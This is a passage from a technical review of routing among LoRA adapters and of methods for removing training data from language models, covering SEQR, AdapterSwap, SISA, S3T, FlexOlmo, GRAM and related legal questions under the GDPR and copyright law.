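The system computes Ax once and multiplies it by each adapter's small R. Fleshman and Van Durme give the routing cost for one token at one layer, with N = 1,000 adapters of rank r = 8, an input of n = 4,096 numbers and k = 20:

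| Method | Growth of cost | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| SpectR | N · r · n | 33 million |
| LAG | N · n + k · r · n | 5 million |
| Arrow | N · n | 4 million |
| SEQR | N · r² | 64,000 |

SEQR's advantage shrinks quickly as the rank rises. At rank 64, which AdapterSwap used in its main experiments, r² is 4,096, so SEQR needs as much computation as Arrow for an input of this size. It would still need 64 times less than SpectR.

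On ten language tasks with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, freezing A barely changed the adapters' average accuracy. SEQR reached 93.5% of the right adapter's performance, LAG 92.9%, Arrow 90.9% and the average of all adapters 67.5%. SEQR's lead over Arrow was statistically significant (p = 0.013), but its lead over LAG was not (p = 0.096). All three routers applied one adapter at a time. On HellaSwag, SEQR reached 87% of the right adapter's accuracy, compared with 52% in the earlier SpectR test on the same base model. This improvement fits the suspicion that averaging caused the earlier low score, although the adapters' training also differed.

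### Whether the largest response marks the right adapter

This approach assumes that an adapter responds most strongly to text like its training data. Fleshman and Van Durme cite earlier research in which neural networks produced larger activations on familiar kinds of input. In their test, however, the raw norms failed once the adapters shared the matrix A, because one adapter, trained to classify encyclopedia entries, gave the largest average response on every dataset.

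They fixed this by measuring the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of each adapter's norm on its own training data, and ranking adapters by

sᵢ = (‖RᵢAx‖ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

This worked much better, but SEQR is only proven to find the adapter with the largest raw norm. The working system picks the adapter whose norm is most unusual relative to that adapter's typical norms, which can be a different one. The operator also needs training data for the calibration and should recalibrate after retraining an adapter.

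Finding the adapter with the largest norm for each token seems to matter less than the theory suggests. Arrow picked that adapter for only 16% of tokens, compared with 10% for random choice among ten, yet its task score was only 2.6 points below SEQR's.

An independent comparison supports calibration more than raw size. Ji, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Parametric Memory Decoding for Zero-Shot Routing in LoRA-Based External Parametric Memory*, built three adapter libraries, covering 15 research papers, 12 subject areas and 8 tasks. Their own router, PMDRouter, divides the squared norm by the squared sizes of the input and of the adapter's matrix, then calibrates the result on training data. The table shows how often each method chose the right adapter, as a range over three base models:

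| Method | Papers | Subject areas | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 31–36% | 9–16% | 11–16% |
| SpectR | 10–19% | 47–60% | 2–36% |
| LAG | 44–64% | 73–79% | 22–33% |
| PMDRouter | 60–66% | 77–79% | 66–92% |
| BM25 keyword search | 82% | 90% | 74% |

LAG's large lead over SpectR is odd, since LAG scores a shortlist of adapters with SpectR. Calibration may explain part of the lead, because Ji and colleagues calibrated LAG as well as their own router. Their appendix describes LAG in two incompatible ways, which is a reason for some caution about its results.

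They did not run SEQR. On the research papers, they found that scoring adapters by ‖Ax‖ alone worked slightly better than using the full response ‖BAx‖. SEQR can't score adapters this way because its adapters share A, so ‖Ax‖ is the same for all of them.

Wang and colleagues' multiple-choice tests are also discouraging for routing from weights. With the 4-billion-parameter model, Arrow scored 72.7%, while two adapters picked at random scored 72.4%. LoGo, a router based on activation norms in the last layer, scored 71.4%. The methods combined their adapters differently, so the scores don't isolate the effect of routing, but they suggest that a good routing rule may add little when the adapters teach similar skills.

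### What the successors leave untested

Routing from the weights has a security advantage over AdapterSwap's retriever. Each score depends only on the query, the base model and the permitted adapters, so changing a restricted partition can't change how the permitted adapters rank. SEQR's calibration preserves this advantage because it uses each adapter's own data. With LAG, the system must remove restricted adapters before making the shortlist, or they could take places from permitted ones.

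Fleshman and Van Durme did not rerun the access or deletion tests in any of the three papers. LAG's library would have suited both tests, since they could have withheld or retrained the adapter for one article and checked whether the model still answered questions about that article. They also didn't compare the new routers with AdapterSwap's retriever on the same data.

The new routers mainly help people who download adapters without the documents used to train them. An AdapterSwap operator has those documents and can search them by keyword. In Ji and colleagues' tests, keyword search beat every weight-based router on the paper and subject-area libraries, the two that most resemble an organisation's partitions.

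## What it means to remove data from a model

Deleting a document from an organisation's files does not change the weights of a model already trained on it, so the model may still recite the text. AdapterSwap retrains the affected adapter without the document. How well this works depends on what "removal" means, and researchers have used the word for quite different results.

### Exact unlearning, approximate unlearning and suppression

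The strictest standard compares two histories. In one, a developer trains a model on a dataset D and then runs a procedure to delete some documents F. In the other, the developer never had F and trains on the rest from the start. Training involves chance, such as the order in which the model sees the documents, so each history can produce many different models with different probabilities. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, require these probabilities to be identical. If A is the training algorithm and U the deletion procedure, then for every set S of possible models

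Pr[U(A(D), F) ∈ S] = Pr[A(D ∖ F) ∈ S]

This is exact unlearning. The simplest way to achieve it is to retrain from scratch without F.

Approximate unlearning alters the trained model so that it ends up close to the retrained one. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 187 works, define "close" with two numbers, ε and ζ:

Pr[U(A(D), F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D ∖ F) ∈ S] + ζ

The inequality must also hold with the two probabilities swapped. When ε = ζ = 0, it defines exact unlearning. Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) write in *Causal Routing for Unlearning* that proving such a bound for a large language model is impractical, so researchers usually test what knowledge remains in the altered model.

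Suppression stops a model from expressing knowledge that remains in its weights. Examples include training a model to refuse and Prenkaj and colleagues' method, although they present it as unlearning. Their method attaches small networks to a frozen model that turn down selected neurons when the input concerns the unwanted topic. Under adversarial questioning, the model recalled 5.2% of the target knowledge, compared with 25% with the strongest competing method, and Prenkaj and colleagues conclude that the knowledge is gone. But the original weights haven't changed, so anyone with the model's files can detach the small networks and recover the original model.

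Evidence of exact unlearning has to come from the training procedure, because inspecting the finished model cannot establish it. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that two training runs can give different weights on the same data or the same weights on different data.

### From SISA to AdapterSwap and S3T

AdapterSwap deletes data in much the same way as SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which Bourtoule and colleagues introduced. Fleshman and colleagues don't cite it. In SISA, the developer splits the data at random into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers by vote. To delete a data point, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. The developer also adds each shard's data to training in slices and saves a copy of the model before adding each slice, so retraining can resume from the last copy saved before the deleted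 point was added.

With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight deletions from a dataset of purchases 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large image collection with 1,000 categories, the speed-up was only 1.36 times for 39 deletions. Accuracy, counting an answer as right if it was among the model's top five, fell by 19 points because each model had seen too few examples of each category. Starting from a pretrained model helped a great deal, and on a smaller image task with ten shards, ordinary accuracy fell by about four points.

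AdapterSwap also starts from a pretrained model, so its adapters don't have to learn language from a single partition. It further differs from SISA in that its partitions follow access rules and one adapter answers each query instead of all of them voting.

Retraining takes time, and until it finishes the affected partition has no usable adapter. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024) address this in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* with a system called S3T. It trains the LoRA matrices one layer at a time, starting with the model's final layer. That layer learns from slice 1 of the training data, the next from slices 1 and 2, and so on. If someone deletes a document from slice 3, the operator switches off every layer that learned from that slice and keeps the rest.

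A deletion from slice 1 would disable every layer, so S3T trains several versions with the slices in different orders. With four slices, it can use the orders 1234, 4123, 3412 and 2341, so that each slice comes first in only one version. After a deletion from slice 1, the version trained in the order 2341 still has three working layers. In a test with five shards, 32 slices and eight orders, S3T handled 1.6 times as many deletion requests as SISA before it needed retraining from scratch. The additional versions require extra training before the system goes into use.

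When S3T switches off layers to delete a document, the model also loses what those layers learned from other documents. None of the remaining weights depend on the deleted document, but the model is not the one that retraining on all the remaining data would have produced. AdapterSwap retrains on everything left in the partition, so its new adapter meets the stricter definition of removal, provided that the operator's other choices, such as the training settings, didn't depend on the deleted document.

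### What the deletion test shows

To test deletion, Fleshman and colleagues measured perplexity on documents while the adapter still knew them, then purged the documents, retrained the adapter and measured again:

| Base model | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 2.9 | 13.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 1.7 | 25.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.8 | 11.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.4 | 15.4 |

After deletion, the model clearly loses its ability to recite the documents, but all four scores are better than in the access test, where the whole website's adapter was missing. This is probably because the retrained adapter learned from other pages of the same site, which share the deleted documents' style, subjects and stock phrases. Exact unlearning allows this, because an adapter never trained on the deleted documents would have learned the same things.

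AdapterSwap's deletion is exact because the new adapter starts from fresh weights and is trained without the document. The rise in perplexity doesn't guarantee this. Gradient ascent, one of the approximate techniques that Lizzo and Heck (2026) review in *Unlearning in LLMs*, runs training in reverse to make unwanted text less probable. It would also raise perplexity, perhaps by more, but could leave much of the underlying knowledge in place.

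The test is still useful for catching mistakes, such as a purged file left in the training folder. The best comparison for this would have been pages from the same website that no adapter had trained on, since deleted pages should score about the same. The paper doesn't report scores for such pages.

### The cost of a deletion

Bourtoule and colleagues found that training time grows in proportion to the amount of data. Judging by document counts, retraining the adapter for the largest of AdapterSwap's 21 websites should therefore be about 12 times faster than retraining one adapter on all the data. For the smallest, PLOS, it should be about 100 times faster. Fleshman and colleagues put the speedup at up to 80 times. Document counts are only a rough guide to the amount of data, especially for PLOS, whose articles are long.

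A document chosen at random is more likely to come from a large site than a small one. When sites are weighted by size to account for this, a deletion requires retraining on about 58,000 documents on average, or 5.5% of the number needed to retrain on everything.

The saving shrinks when an operator collects requests and handles them together, because they fall in different partitions. With S equal partitions and K random requests, the expected number of adapters to retrain is

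S · (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K)

For 21 partitions, this gives:

| Requests in the batch | Adapters to retrain | Share of the full retraining cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 22% |
| 21 | 13.5 | 64% |
| 63 | 20 | 95% |

This agrees with Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that sharding stops helping at around three requests per shard. They also cite evidence that real requests are rare, at roughly one per million data points. At that rate, AdapterSwap's collection of about a million documents would receive about one request.

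Removal requests aren't always random, so Bourtoule and colleagues suggest putting data that people are likely to withdraw into separate shards. In AdapterSwap, an operator could give documents with a disputed licence their own partition. If the owner then withdrew all of them, the operator could discard that partition's adapter and retrain only the retriever.

### What survives the retraining

The most serious limit is that retraining an adapter can't remove what the base model has already learned. The test documents are public web pages, and the developers of Falcon, Gemma, Llama-2 and Mistral may have trained on the same pages. AdapterSwap relies on an assumption that Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues state explicitly for S3T, that deletion requests concern only the fine-tuning data. This is reasonable for a hospital's private records, which are unlikely to be in a base model's training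 data, but much less so for news articles or song lyrics.

Duplicate data is another problem. If a patient's letter is in both the cardiology partition and the complaints partition, the operator has to find both copies and retrain both adapters. The method doesn't include a way to find the copies.

A deleted document may also have helped to set the retriever's projection and clouds. Bourtoule and colleagues considered a similar trained component for SISA and decided against it, partly because a deletion could force them to retrain it too. Fleshman and colleagues mention refitting AdapterSwap's retriever only for new adapters, not after a deletion. Without a refit, deletion from the whole system is not exact, even if the replacement adapter was trained without the document.

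*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) describes how an attacker who compares a model's answers before and after even a perfect deletion may be able to infer what the operator removed.

### Dividing the data earlier or more finely

One response to the base-model problem is to separate the data during pretraining, when a model acquires most of its knowledge. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) starts from a public model with 7 billion parameters. Each data owner copies the model's feed-forward layers and trains the copy on private data, while the public model stays frozen. The final model combines these copies, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. A dataset can be removed by removing its expert. Without the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same on most other tasks.

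Shi and colleagues also tested whether training text could be extracted from FlexOlmo. They supplied the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematical documents and counted a document as extracted if at least one of ten continuations was at least 90% similar to the original. The rate was 0.7% for FlexOlmo with its mathematics expert and 0.1% for the public model, which had never seen the documents. The public model's rate was above zero because some openings have only one obvious continuation. A deletion test can therefore show apparent leaks even when removal is complete.

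FlexOlmo's opt-out works well for whole datasets but poorly for single documents. Each expert trained on 50 billion tokens, so deleting one document exactly would mean repeating a very large training run. The guarantee also has a small gap, because an optional final step tunes the routing for all the experts together, using public documents chosen to resemble each private dataset. If an owner later withdraws a dataset, it will still have influenced the routing among the remaining experts. Skipping the step avoids this influence and lowers the average score only from 52.4 to 51.3.

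GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), introduced in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), separates knowledge within a single pretraining run. It adds a small module to each feed-forward layer for every restricted subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. Text on a subject always updates that subject's module. In the main experiment, it also updated the shared weights about half the time, so some restricted knowledge remains after the operator removes the module. Removal is therefore approximate by design, which suits a developer who wants to withhold dangerous skills better than one who must erase a particular person's letter.

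Memory adapters divide the data more finely than AdapterSwap does. In *Memory Adapters Enable Fast, Flexible Knowledge Unlearning in LLMs*, presented in 2026, Grimes, Kuo and colleagues confine what a model learns from each text to a separate small set of parameters. An operator can then drop any combination of documents, or include a document for one query and leave it out for the next. This would remove most of the retraining that AdapterSwap requires. The evidence so far is strong performance on TOFU, a test of how well models forget fictional authors, which doesn't prove that nothing remains of the removed data.

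### Whether approximate unlearning removes knowledge

Partitioning has to happen before training. For a model that is already trained, an approximate method may be the only practical choice, but Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* that current methods suppress knowledge rather than remove it. The usual check is to train the altered model briefly on related text. If the knowledge was only hidden, it comes back quickly.

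Roland and colleagues ran this check on models with 800 million parameters. Their score is the fraction of its training run that an ordinary model, trained on all the data, needed to reach the same level as the tested model. A score of 1 means no removal, and 0.5 means the tested model is at the level the ordinary model reached halfway through training.

| Method | After removal | After brief retraining |
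|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the subject | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| LoRA adapter removed from a filtered base model | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| GRAM module removed | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| MaxEnt, an approximate unlearning method | 0.46 | 0.91 |

MaxEnt looked the most thorough until the brief retraining, which undid most of its effect with about half a million tokens. The LoRA result is encouraging for AdapterSwap because the designs are very similar. But the researchers had first filtered the restricted subjects out of the base model's training data, which most AdapterSwap operators can't do.

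The same team then removed the labels from half of the training data, so restricted text ended up in the general material. The score after removing the LoRA adapter rose to 0.85, while GRAM's was 0.60. Separation by adapter is therefore only as reliable as the records of which data belongs where, so stray copies are a serious risk.

In experiments with images and text, Zhang, Xia and colleagues similarly found that many approximate methods remove knowledge only shallowly, and that small changes to the weights can bring it back. In one test on an image classifier, however, fine-tuning on the remaining data held up about as well as full retraining, while gradient ascent did not.

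Newer methods may do better. Keivan Rezaei and colleagues at the University of Maryland use copies of the model saved during training, according to TRAILS's *UMD Team Develops Precise “Undo Button” for AI Memory*. They take a copy from before the model saw the unwanted data, train it briefly on that data, and subtract the resulting change from the final model. The method did well on TOFU and on tests with copyrighted books. The subtracted change is still an estimate, because each step of the original training built on earlier steps, and the data may have affected the model differently then than in the short rerun.

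Lizzo and Heck make the main case against exact methods, calling SISA-style sharding "rarely practical for modern LLMs" because it needs special training pipelines and far more storage. This is a fair objection to training many complete language models, but it applies less to AdapterSwap, which uses ordinary LoRA training and stores adapters instead of full models. However, AdapterSwap avoids those requirements by leaving pretraining out of its guarantee, so the objection still holds for anything the base model has learned.

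### Erasure and copyright duties

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand that an organisation erase their personal data without undue delay. They can do so only on certain grounds, for example if they withdraw the consent on which the processing relied or if the processing was unlawful. The right has exceptions, including for data the law requires an organisation to keep, so a hospital may have to refuse to erase a medical record.

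The duty applies to a model's weights only if they contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant (Opinion 28/2024, December 2024). Authorities have to judge this case by case. An adapter trained on patient records would probably not count as anonymous if it memorised them as thoroughly as the adapters in the AdapterSwap experiments memorised their documents.

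The opinion also says that authorities may order the erasure of unlawfully processed data or, where that is not possible, of the whole dataset or the model itself. AdapterSwap could make an order to erase only the data workable, because an operator could erase the record, retrain one adapter and keep the rest of the system. Logs of the retraining would help the operator show that it had complied.

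Retraining the adapter would not change the base model or erase the original file, its backups, saved copies of the old adapter or stored answers that quote the record. Under the opinion, an organisation that deploys another company's model should also make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer processed personal data unlawfully, and retraining an adapter cannot replace that assessment.

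Courts have disagreed about whether a model's weights can contain a copy of a work. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI, holding that song lyrics memorised in a model's weights were reproductions under copyright law. The same month, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image model was not an "infringing copy" because it did not store the works. The cases involved different laws and different evidence of memorisation, and both were first-instance decisions.

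Under the Munich court's reasoning, an adapter that can recite a song is a copy of it, and replacing the adapter with one trained without the song would end that copying. If the base model can also recite the lyrics, as it may well do with a famous song, that copy would remain. Retraining wouldn't cancel any damages owed for copies the operator had already made.
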